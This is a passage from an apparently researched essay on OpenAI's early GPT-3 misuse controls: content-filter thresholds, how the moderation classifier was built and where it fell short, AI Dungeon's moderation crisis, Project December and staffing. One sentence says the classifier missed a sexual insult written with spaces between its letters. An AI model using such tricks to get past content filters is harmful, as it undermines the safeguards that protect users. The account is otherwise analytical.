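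Adler gave no figures and did not say whether -0.355 was the threshold before or after the change. Developers were using -0.355 in July 2021. *OpenAI JS content filter*, which aliyeysides last updated in April 2022, still used it and included a note to make sure it had not changed. Checking was sensible because each developer's program had its own copy of the threshold, so if OpenAI published a better one, applications would keep using the old one until somebody edited them.

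### Why most flags are wrong

Even a much better filter would have flagged mostly safe text, because unsafe text was rare, as machine-written posts were in the GPT-2 detector example. Suppose an application produces 10,000 texts and 1% of them are unsafe. A filter that catches 95% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would flag 95 unsafe texts and 495 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
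|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, or about 16%.

Raising the threshold can increase the share of flags that are correct without improving the model. If a higher threshold lowers the share of unsafe texts caught to 80% and the share of safe texts flagged to 1%, the filter flags 80 unsafe and 99 safe texts, so about 45% of its flags are correct. It misses 15 more unsafe texts but raises 396 fewer false alarms. Most people would accept that tradeoff for swearing, but probably not for encouragement to commit suicide.

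Some of the worst content was also far rarer than 1%. OpenAI's researchers found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. If the filter in the table screened only for self-harm, it would find about four cases in 10,000 prompts and raise 500 false alarms.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the flags are used. If the application just generates another completion, a false alarm costs a fraction of a cent and adds a second or two of delay. A filter whose flags are right one time in six may be good enough for that, but it is far too unreliable to use for closing accounts.

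### The moderation endpoint of August 2022

OpenAI replaced the filter on 10 August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced a moderation endpoint, a separate API address where developers could send text for classification. The endpoint was free only for checking content from OpenAI's own API. Adler was one of the announcement's eight authors.

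The endpoint returned a score for each category and a true-or-false result, so developers no longer needed the template or the arithmetic. Inworld, an OpenAI customer, used the endpoint to keep its virtual characters' lines appropriate for their audiences. OpenAI expected it to make language models usable in sensitive settings such as schools.

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the same team explained how it had built the classifier. The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with additional separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The endpoint did not include harassment at first because OpenAI was still working on that category.

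These are five of the nine categories in OpenAI's content rules. The other four (political content, spam, deception and malware) are absent, and most of them are hard to recognise from the text alone.

Within each area, the researchers tried to separate harmful text from other text on the same subject. Their definition of undesired content excluded sex education, neutral mentions of an ethnic group, and racist remarks quoted to criticise them. But they labelled "I will kill you" as violence, while acknowledging that it may be acceptable in fiction, so a thriller writer's text would still be flagged.

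### Teaching people to label

The classifier learned from examples that people had labelled, so the labels had to be consistent. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement and disagreed. The researchers therefore met them regularly to discuss borderline cases, and added examples and clearer definitions to the instructions.

Accuracy alone was a poor measure of the annotators' work. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 96.6% of texts were safe, so an annotator who marked everything as safe would have been 96.6% accurate without catching any undesired texts. Auditors instead checked ten texts per category that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model rated as probably undesired. The first group revealed false alarms, and the second revealed undesired texts the annotators had missed.

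To find remaining labelling mistakes, the researchers periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it label the other half. Auditors checked a portion of the texts on which the model and the annotator disagreed. If annotators had mislabelled more than 30% of that portion, they relabelled all the disputed texts.

The annotators had to read disturbing material. Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted the annotators before they agreed to the work, that the contractors who employed them offered mental-health support, and that they could stop at any time.

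### Finding rare examples

Labelling random texts is a slow way to collect examples of something that occurs once in several thousand texts, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps choose the examples for training the next one. Software drew a large random sample of customers' traffic, masked personal information and ran the model to score every text. It then chose texts for labelling: some at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model's predictions were least certain.

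High-scoring texts were useful because they were likely to be undesired. Uncertain ones helped the model learn the boundary between acceptable and undesired text, and random ones kept the training data from drifting too far from ordinary traffic. The random texts also gave annotators a chance to find harmful text that the model would never have picked out.

The researchers compared active learning with random selection. Both started from the same 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 texts from customers' traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively chosen texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 in a batch of 2,000 instead of one at most. The models trained on the actively chosen texts also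 did better in every category.

The first version of the classifier had almost no training data in some categories, so the researchers had GPT-3 write examples. One prompt asked for a teenage girl's forum post about a friend who cuts herself, with some spelling errors and the word "camera" in it. Varying such details kept the examples from all sounding alike. But the classifier got worse when the researchers added a large amount of generated text that nobody had checked.

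### "Black women" and black blankets

An early version of the classifier labeled the phrase "black women" hateful with high confidence. The phrase "all immigrants" caused a similar problem. Of the 21 training examples that contained it, 17 were undesired, so the model had apparently learned to flag the phrase itself rather than what a text said about immigrants.

The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about people hateful and those about objects safe, so the model had to detect an insult and a group together to classify them correctly. But the classifier OpenAI released could still score a text higher for hate if it contained the word "gay", and higher for sexual content if it contained "her". People writing about their own lives could therefore trigger it without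 insulting anyone.

The classifier was also easy to fool in some cases. When a sexual insult was written with spaces between its letters, the classifier reacted only to the last two letters. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages, so the Romanian developer could not count on a better result.

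### How accurate was it?

The researchers measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct (16% in the example above), and recall is the share of undesired texts that the filter catches (95%). Changing the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of undesired texts in the test.

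They compared their classifier with Perspective, a tool for spotting toxic comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. On public web text and generated text that OpenAI's annotators had labelled, the results were:

| Category | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Self-harm | no such category | 0.81 |

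OpenAI had an advantage in this test because it had written the definitions, and Perspective's categories for sexual content and harassment matched them only roughly. On a set of comments that Jigsaw had labelled, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories. Tests that came from neither company are more informative. In these, OpenAI's classifier had a fairly small lead over Perspective at finding hate, scoring 0.65 to 0.60 on Twitter and 0.91 to 0.88 on the white-supremacist forum Stormfront.

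OpenAI advertised the endpoint as "faster and more accurate", but the published comparison is with Perspective rather than the filter the endpoint replaced. The claim is easy to believe given Adler's description of that filter, though it is hard to say how large the improvement was.

Customers' traffic was harder to classify than some public tests suggested. Academic datasets consist mostly of short texts from sources like Twitter and Wikipedia, while API users sent much longer texts, often with several examples in the prompt. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts scored 0.06 for self-harm on real traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from customers raised it to 0.62. Even then, harassment reached only 0.45, which probably explains why OpenAI withheld that category.

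The researchers also tried to make the public data more useful by training the model to ignore differences between public text and customers' text. When the only labels came from public data, this raised the self-harm score from 0.06 to 0.28. It hardly helped once training included labelled customer texts.

OpenAI had these texts only because it sold access instead of publishing the weights. The texts came from customers who had consented to this use and could withdraw.

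### What the new endpoint let through

In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer called vaibhav.garg tested a profane insult on both systems. The old filter labelled it 2, but the new endpoint did not flag it and gave it low scores in every category. Garg called this a regression and asked for a profanity category.

Another developer, ruby_coder, replied that swearing was normal in films and on television, that moderation should not be "a nanny for adults", and that anyone who disagreed could put a simple word filter in front of the model. Garg already had such a filter, and argued that a replacement should be able to do what its predecessor did and that some applications need stricter limits on language than television does.

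The old filter treated profanity, hatred and sexual content as one category, which helped Garg but ruined the card game. The new one had separate scores, so a developer could be strict about threats and lenient about sexual content, or the reverse. But developers could adjust only the categories that OpenAI had chosen. Garg tried setting a limit on the sum of the scores, but the swearing still got through because none of the scores was high.

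In 2026 the endpoint is still free and classifies text and images in 13 categories. OpenAI can also return the scores with a generated answer, and it tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies rather than as automatic decisions to block. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the current model scores 0.88 for violence on public text, up from 0.74 in 2022, but its score for hate is 0.79, about the same as before.

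## Detecting and stopping misuse after launch

OpenAI kept monitoring applications after launch because an approved customer could drop its safeguards after the review, and users could type things that no reviewer had thought of. OpenAI published little about how it did this, but two cases from 2021, the game AI Dungeon and the chatbot service Project December, show most of the steps.

### From a flag to a closed account

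Quotas and rate limits were the simplest control because they worked without anyone monitoring accounts. A spammer who wanted a million tweet-length posts needed about 70 million tokens, roughly forty times what $100 bought from the largest GPT-3 model. The spammer would probably have had to request a larger quota, which would have given OpenAI's staff a reason to look at the account.

Within those limits, OpenAI searched customers' traffic for forbidden uses. When it found one, it could tell the customer what had to change and cut off access if the customer refused. OpenAI also held "detailed retrospective reviews" of safety incidents.

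The person who broke a rule was often a user of the customer's product rather than the customer. OpenAI had no accounts for AI Dungeon's players, so it could not ban them individually. It could only cut off Latitude, the company that made the game, which would also cut off more than 20,000 players a day. That threat gave OpenAI a lot of power over Latitude, but Latitude, which had about 20 employees, had to tell the players apart.

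Customers were also responsible for filtering at first. Steven Adler, OpenAI's former product safety lead, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company later took over much of this work, partly by building safer behaviour into its models.

### AI Dungeon's exemption

Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The first version ran on GPT-2, and the game had more than a million players within about six weeks, according to Utah Business.

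Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) recounts that sexual content appeared in AI Dungeon almost immediately. Some players looked for it, while others complained that the game introduced it unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. In the early months, players also posted warnings that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that it improved the erotica, because the model used more euphemisms. Latitude also tried a filter that replaced the word "rape" with "respect", then dropped it.

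OpenAI gave Latitude, the company behind the game *AI Dungeon*, early access to GPT-3 in summer 2020. The two companies worked together for several weeks and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on text from the game, according to Latitude's post announcing the model. Paying players got the model, called Dragon, in July. OpenAI used the game in its marketing to show what its technology could do.

OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. Wired gives no reason, but a likely one is that the filters would have ruined the game. Latitude later complained that they did not allow sex or fantasy violence, which are common in adventure stories.

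The exemption seems inconsistent with how OpenAI reviewed other products. Its reviewers treated open-endedness as a key risk, but AI Dungeon, one of the most open-ended products on the API, let players ask for almost anything and had fewer safeguards than a tool for sorting support tickets.

Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Utah Business in February 2021 that the company would rather help players avoid content they disliked than "clamp down on things". Two months later, OpenAI required Latitude to police players' stories.

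### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI told Wired that in April a new monitoring system had revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman said that content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but that this one was not.

Latitude gives a different account of the beginning in *OpenAI and Filters*, writing that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts can be true, because Latitude was describing published stories, while OpenAI's system could also find private ones.

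Latitude adds that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit this material. That fits Adler's recollection that OpenAI had rules about uses but no content policy when he joined in December 2020. OpenAI's changelog lists no general content rules until November 2021, so OpenAI may have given this rule to Latitude directly.

Nobody at either company disputed the rule, but enforcing it went badly. Latitude said it could either adopt OpenAI's filter or build its own very quickly, and that "the risk of getting shut down was real". It built its own and switched it on as a test on 26 April without telling players. Players began seeing the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", and Latitude did not explain until the next day.

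The filter seems to have reacted to individual words rather than what was happening in a scene. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said that the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle after the player used a swear word, and that the game would not let a mother in another story hug her children goodbye. Players also posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have caught but didn't.

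Latitude's staff checked flagged stories by hand, including private ones. They stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they might go on to read the player's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". Latitude later wrote that it had to moderate by hand to comply with OpenAI's requirements.

The first version of the system also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text they had not written. Players found unsafe material in Latitude's fine-tuning data, and Latitude later found some in OpenAI's base model too. The game could therefore write a forbidden scene on its own. Because AI Dungeon resends the story to the model at each turn, that scene would become part of the player's next request.

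A word filter can flag the same sentence whether a player kept asking for abusive content or the model added it unprompted to a story about dragons. The first case is misuse and the second is misalignment, and OpenAI had not anticipated in its rules that the two could be confused in this way.

### The players' revolt

Players cancelled subscriptions and drove the game's rating on Google's app store from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. The moderators of an unofficial chat server for players effectively closed it for a while so they could sleep. Over 6,000 people joined the server of NovelAI, a planned competitor, within days. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI could not monitor.

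Most of the anger was about privacy. Many players accepted a ban on sexual content involving children but had assumed that nobody read their private stories. A player who had survived child sexual abuse told Vice that the game had been a way to work through it, and compared the new system to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 clippings of private text from AI Dungeon stories on the forum 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to one contractor at Taskup, a company that OpenAI's data-labelling vendor was using. Latitude had no contract with Taskup. People have to read and label some text before software can recognise abuse, and players had no say in who did this work.

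In August, Latitude ended manual moderation and announced a compromise with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes the announcement. If a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would no longer block the request but would send it to one of Latitude's own models, so the player could continue, though more slowly.

Latitude later changed its main AI provider and stopped depending on a single one. It never moderates unpublished single-player stories, according to its *AI Dungeon Guidebook*. Instead, it limits what the model can write and does not penalize players who run into those limits. This avoids punishing players for the model's mistakes, but it also means Latitude does not try to identify players who deliberately seek the blocked content.

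### What the 31% figure counts

The best-known statistic about AI Dungeon comes from a player using the name AetherDevSecOps, who found a security flaw that exposed private stories and described it in the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021). Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms that the player had access between 15 and 19 April, just before the new filter was introduced.

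The player downloaded all 343,000 adventures created in those four days. Removing multiplayer games, copied adventures and any beyond a user's first five left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million inputs. A program then searched the inputs for words from a list. It counted an adventure as explicit if it contained a word that people use only in a sexual sense. If the only listed words it contained also have non-sexual meanings, the program counted it as "not safe for work" but not explicit.

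By this method, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3% were not safe for work. The player called these lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But an adventure was counted if just one of its inputs contained a listed word, and the average adventure had about 21 inputs, so the figures do not mean that a third of all the text was pornographic.

The count also left out everything the model wrote, so it cannot show how often the game introduced sex by itself. It did not separate stories about adults from stories about children either. It is therefore evidence that erotica was very common in AI Dungeon, but not that sexual stories about children, the material OpenAI objected to in April, were common.

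Adler's essay, reprinted by DT Next, cites only "one analysis" for its figure of more than 30%. That analysis was very probably the player's report, since the essay and the report both use the words "explicitly lewd". If so, the two figures are not independent evidence. OpenAI has not published its own count.

### Project December

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California, wanted to try GPT-3 but had no access until a Twitter follower sent him a login for the private beta. In summer 2020 he used it to build Project December, a website where anyone could pay $5 to talk to a chatbot, as Jason Fagone of the San Francisco Chronicle reported in *The Jessica Simulation* (2021).

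Visitors could choose a ready-made character, such as the friendly "Samantha", or create one from a short description and a sample of how it should talk. The chatbot ran on a borrowed account. OpenAI's guidelines ruled out open-ended chatbots, and its reviewers had not approved this one for public release.

Joshua Barbeau, a 33-year-old freelance writer in Canada, used the site in September 2020 to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease eight years earlier. He entered some of her old messages and a paragraph about her. The first conversation lasted about ten hours, with breaks. Barbeau knew that it was software, but he cried. Over the next months he felt calmer and less guilty about being alive, which he credited partly to the chatbot.

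The AI also made mistakes, such as calling Pereira's sister "our daughter", which Barbeau gently corrected. Another of Pereira's sisters doubted that this was a healthy way to grieve and asked what would happen if the AI were no longer available. Her question was relevant because OpenAI acted within weeks of the article.

After the Chronicle published the story in July 2021, Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI replied that it was concerned about what people were training their chatbots to say, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). It told Rohrer to restrict the service or close it, and one condition was an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he posted that OpenAI had e-mailed "Samantha's death sentence". Samantha continued to run for a while on weaker models.

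Rohrer argued that the users were consenting adults and that it was "laughable" to call such chatbots dangerous. Rohrer also described a conversation with a machine as "the most private conversation you can have", because no other person was involved. Rohrer conceded that some users had probably made sexual chatbots, but considered that their own business. NDTV (2021) reported that by 11 September Rohrer was telling other developers to stop using GPT-3.

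OpenAI made nobody available to the Chronicle and did not answer the technology site The Register, so its side comes mostly from Rohrer. He said the company worried that users would make racist or overtly sexual chatbots, and that a chatbot might influence someone, for instance by telling them to kill themselves. Adler later described GPT-3 as "quite unhinged" and said OpenAI had been debating what role AI companions and counsellors should have. The Next Web's *I can't believe I have to say this* (2021) defended OpenAI on different grounds, arguing that Rohrer was encouraging people to think a text generator was close to sentient.

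Every message already passed through OpenAI's servers, which weakens the privacy argument against monitoring. Rohrer normally could not read users' conversations, so if a chatbot had encouraged someone to commit suicide, nobody at Project December would have known. But the harm OpenAI feared was only a possibility, and the service had already given Barbeau relief. A monitoring tool might have protected other users without taking the service from him, but Rohrer rejected it.

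Project December had run on someone else's login for about a year. OpenAI seems to have acted only after a newspaper had described the service at length and its developer had asked for more capacity.

### What OpenAI expected and what it found

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, including medical spammers and people using it for racist role-play. The misuse covered a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation OpenAI had prepared for. OpenAI had not anticipated some of it, and other kinds were more common than it had expected.

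OpenAI had capped output length to limit disinformation, but found in a pilot of longer outputs that the caps had little effect on violations. A cap applies to a single request, so someone who wants a 1,200-token article under a 300-token cap can ask for it in four parts. Spammers and racist role-players need only a few sentences at a time, so a cap hardly affects them.

OpenAI gave no figures for the pilot, and "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret because an "actor" could be a developer or an end user. A few hundred would be around 1% of the platform's tens of thousands of developers, but a much smaller share of the end users, who far outnumbered them. OpenAI did not say how many cases involved spam, how many it found through monitoring, or how many of the people it stopped came back with new accounts.

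Statistics on incidents would have clarified some of this. OpenAI does not appear to have published any in 2022, although it had said in March that it might. In May 2024 it described five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write short comments and longer articles. These accounts of particular cases do not show how common misuse was. Adler has since asked OpenAI for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly.

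The 2024 cases also suggest that OpenAI's forecast was early rather than wrong. Political operators did eventually use language models, but by then the models were much better and far more people had access to them.

### Two tests of GPT-3 as a propagandist

Outside researchers had meanwhile tested how GPT-3 could help a propagandist. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute had previously fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), they reported that GPT-3 produced extremist text without fine-tuning when the prompt included suitable examples. It answered questions like a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory, wrote forum threads in which neo-Nazis discussed genocide, and imitated a mass shooter's manifesto.

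McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text, and that an extremist would need little skill to use it for this purpose. They judged OpenAI's safeguards to be strong and worried more about uncontrolled copies of the technology.

Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divided the work of a disinformation campaign into six tasks in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*:

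| Task | What GPT-3 had to write |
|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate-change denial |
| Elaboration | A news story that fits a given worldview, starting from a headline |
| Manipulation | A new version of an article with a different slant |
| Seeding | A new conspiracy theory in the style of QAnon |
| Wedging | Messages that set groups against each other, for instance by religion |
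| Persuasion | Arguments meant to change a reader's mind |

GPT-3 did best at reiteration, where it needed little human help. For longer stories, the researchers got consistent results only after fine-tuning. These findings, published in May 2021, are consistent with OpenAI's later view that short posts could be the greater risk. OpenAI reported this change in its view ten months after the findings came out.

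For the persuasion task, people picked the best of GPT-3's messages and showed them to survey respondents. After reading five short messages against sanctions on China, twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions as in a group that had read none. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-2 surveys, which asked only whether a story seemed credible. Still, the respondents answered right after reading, whereas in a real campaign they would have seen the other side's arguments in between.

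### Why the logs and the tests disagree

The two studies found that GPT-3 could write effective propaganda, while OpenAI mostly reported catching spammers and role-players. These findings are compatible because the studies measured what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it, while OpenAI counted the people it caught.

Besides text, a propaganda campaign needs accounts that look real and an attentive audience, and GPT-3 supplied neither. Buchanan and colleagues therefore recommended that defenders look for the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than try to recognise machine-written text. A seller of medical products has a simpler job, since a few sales can pay for many e-mails, and a role-player does not need an audience.

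The API probably also deterred the most careful offenders, because a foreign intelligence service that used GPT-3 would have left a record of its drafts with an American company. If this kept such services away, the low number of political cases was partly due to the controls and would be a poor reason to relax them.

Monitoring also detects mainly the kinds of misuse it was designed to find. AI Dungeon's players had publicly reported sexual scenes with children long before April 2021, when OpenAI says it discovered them through a new monitoring system. Political posts that look like ordinary campaigning are easy to miss. In March 2022, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it "might still be failing to detect".

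OpenAI also could not see what people did after they left. Some of AI Dungeon's players moved to NovelAI, where they could write the same stories with an open model. After the August compromise, OpenAI could also see less of what the remaining players did, because requests flagged by its filter went to Latitude's models instead of GPT-3. OpenAI's traffic could therefore contain less prohibited content even if players had not changed what they wrote.

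## Who ran these controls: product, policy and alignment staff

At the end of 2020, six months after opening its API, OpenAI had about 180 employees. About 30 were on the applied team, which turned research into products, according to Steven Adler's interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The main alignment group had seven members, as Jacob Hilton recalled in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), written while he worked at the company. Over the next two years, product and policy staff wrote the rules, reviewed applications and dealt with violations.

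There is little sign that alignment researchers ever policed misuse, because OpenAI had no API customers before June 2020, so it doesn't follow that they had handed this job over to product and policy staff. Their later work also affected misuse, so the two jobs were not strictly separate.

### Researchers and policy staff on GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI's main decision about misuse was whether to publish GPT-2, and both researchers and policy staff signed the February announcement. The seven people who signed included Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on the model; Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who led research; and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy.

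Four of the seven also signed the May update, along with four new colleagues. The first name listed changed from Radford in February, when much of the post was about what GPT-2 could do, to Brundage in May, when the subject was how to release it. In the update, OpenAI also invited readers to meet its "language, safety, and policy teams" at a machine-learning conference and discuss the release strategy, so the company already had separate teams working on the same decision.

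A list of names doesn't show what each person did or who made the final decision. A mixed group like this could handle a few decisions in nine months, but it would have been slow to answer a customer who wanted to launch a product within days.

### A manager for product safety

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes. He worked with other teams to decide which uses the company was comfortable with, turn those decisions into policies, and work out how to detect and respond to violations. He also had to keep the API useful to customers. Engineers' time was scarce, so he looked for small improvements, such as changing the content filter's thresholds.

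His manager was Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer by August 2022. Product safety therefore began inside the part of the company that was trying to win customers. This made products easier to change before launch but also exposed the rules to commercial pressure.

Adler described one form of that pressure. When another AI developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, OpenAI treated this as a significant reason to allow it too. If a competitor already sells a tool for writing tweets, for example, a second one may add little harm. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and Adler warned that they could keep dropping safeguards until few were left. An alignment researcher choosing a training method would have had less reason to check what competitors permitted.

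### The departures to Anthropic

About a week after Adler started, Murati told him that OpenAI was announcing a group of departures that day. By his account, about seven people, including two of the GPT-3 paper's three main authors, left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. More people left over the next two or three months, often to join Anthropic's founders. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, also left around then to found the Alignment Research Center.

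Adler understood the dispute to be about when it was responsible to deploy a model. OpenAI could learn things from real customers that it could not learn in a laboratory, but a model might still be too poorly controlled to release. In Adler's view, the people who left thought OpenAI had started selling AI too early, given its technical means of governing how people used the model, but they did not oppose selling AI in itself. There were also unsettled questions about AI's role in society.

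Adler's account is second-hand, because most of the argument took place before he arrived, and he told listeners to take it "with a grain of salt". His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had heard instead that the founders of Anthropic preferred fundamental research to building products. Anthropic's later success in selling AI products fits Adler's version better, though its founders could also have changed their minds.

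If Adler is right, the controls on misuse helped divide the company, and some of the people who wanted to wait were researchers. He thought that under other circumstances his job would have involved a lot of diplomacy between them and the colleagues who stayed. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, three of the seven signers of the GPT-2 announcement, were among Anthropic's founders. OpenAI lost several people who had worked across research and release policy just as it was making product safety a separate job. Their departure may have done more than any plan to separate product safety from research and release policy.

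Hilton wrote that of the seven people on the Reflection team, later renamed the Alignment team, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, mostly stopped at OpenAI after its leader, Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic.

A commenter on Hilton's post called the statement about the Reflection team literally true but misleading. The commenter said that many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other roles, including engineering, and that they disagreed with its leaders mostly about safety. Another commenter, apparently a former employee, wrote that safety-minded staff had resisted several decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was connected to many of the departures. These comments suggest that team names did not reliably show who at OpenAI worried about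 safety.

### The safety specialists

Developers who applied to launch a product dealt with staff OpenAI called safety specialists. In jkane's forum thread, the employee posting as rosiecam, very probably Rosie Campbell, said she had recently joined to work on "the user experience of our API with respect to safety" and hoped to get the "safety specialist team" more involved in the forum.

"User experience" is a product designer's term, and much of the work in the thread was customer service. One developer asked whether a product had to meet every requirement in the pre-launch questionnaire before approval, because building all the safeguards first might waste time on something nobody wanted. Campbell replied that the questionnaire contained no requirements and was only meant to help OpenAI identify risks, and asked which safeguards the developer was worried about.

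An exchange like this takes a few minutes and requires no machine-learning research, but the employee has to be able to explain the rules. It can also affect safety, because a developer who misunderstands a form may give up or leave out something a reviewer needs to know.

By August 2022, OpenAI had an Applied Safety team and a Trust and Safety team. Hilton names both but does not describe their work. Online platforms usually use "trust and safety" for staff who deal with abusive users, so the second team probably investigated accounts. Adler had described writing policies, detecting violations and responding to them as a single role, which OpenAI seems to have divided as its number of customers grew.

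### Counting researchers in August 2022

Hilton gave approximate numbers for OpenAI's researchers, who made up about half the company:

- **Capabilities research:** 100
- **Alignment research:** 30
- **Policy research:** 15

Capabilities researchers try to make models more powerful. Hilton's figures imply that the company had about 290 people and that roughly one in five of its researchers worked on alignment.

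The figures do not show how many people worked on misuse, because Hilton gave no numbers for Applied Safety or Trust and Safety. Not all 15 policy researchers studied misuse, since they included a Governance team that advised OpenAI's leaders on how to avoid existential risk from AI. The alignment group had clearly grown since 2020, but it is impossible to say whether it was larger or smaller than the staff policing customers.

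Sam Altman, Murati, Adler and Jan Leike, who headed alignment research, reviewed a draft of Hilton's post. They were well placed to correct a wrong number, though Altman and Murati also had an interest in how the company looked. Hilton described the categories as loose because researchers on different teams often worked together.

In March 2026, Hilton warned readers that many of the post's claims were out of date and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He added that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He roughly endorsed his May 2024 retrospective's assessment of how accurate the post had been in 2022, though his views had since become somewhat more negative. He did not specifically withdraw the headcounts, so they remain usable as one employee's estimates for a single month. His favourable opinions of OpenAI's leaders call for more caution.

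### InstructGPT, an alignment project that customers liked

InstructGPT is the clearest case of alignment research changing the product. OpenAI wrote in March 2022 that it had begun the project to make progress on long-term alignment problems, not for commercial reasons. OpenAI had an obvious motive to describe a popular product this way, but the alignment group's earlier use of a similar method to train models to summarise text gives the claim some support.

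Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps. For the request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the steps would look like this:

1. A contractor writes a good answer, and the researchers train GPT-3 to imitate it and thousands of others.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, placing a simple story about astronauts above a lecture on gravity. The researchers use the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer.
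3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

The reward model let the contractors influence far more answers than they could have read. A content filter also applies people's judgements to text they have never seen, but it screens text a model has already written, whereas training with a reward model changes what the model tends to write.

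Contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI tested the InstructGPT models in a private beta before making them the API's default, and reported that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred them. Customers no longer had to fill their prompts with examples to keep the model on task, which left more room for their own text.

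When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data for InstructGPT, they asked contractors to prioritize helping the user over avoiding harm. This partly explains why the model could write more toxic text than GPT-3 on request. Product and policy staff still had to deal with the people who asked for such text.

OpenAI's subtler example of the same problem was fully automated copywriting, which can benefit its user while filling the internet with poor text. Better alignment with the user makes such a tool more useful but does not settle whether OpenAI should sell it.

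### People and tools that crossed between teams

InstructGPT also depended on the product, because the researchers trained it partly on prompts that API users had typed into the Playground. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of products, co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

OpenAI's main public account of misuse, published in March 2022, had eight authors, including Brundage, Adler and Leike, the head of alignment. Leike may have contributed mainly to the passages about InstructGPT, so his authorship is not evidence that he worked on spam or account closures. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, co-wrote the account and the papers on InstructGPT and the moderation classifier.

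Teams also shared tools. OpenAI used its classifiers for forbidden content to remove such text from the training data for later models, so a rule first written to limit customers could also affect what the next model learned. For example, whoever drew the line between a violent threat and a battle scene also helped decide which battle scenes stayed in the training data.

Adler and Campbell moved from product safety to longer-term questions. After working on the deployment of GPT-4, Adler joined the governance team, where the two led evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Adler later studied AI agents and how to prepare for artificial general intelligence. Their careers suggest that product safety work could lead to research on more powerful systems, although two people are a small sample.

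### Why the daily work divided

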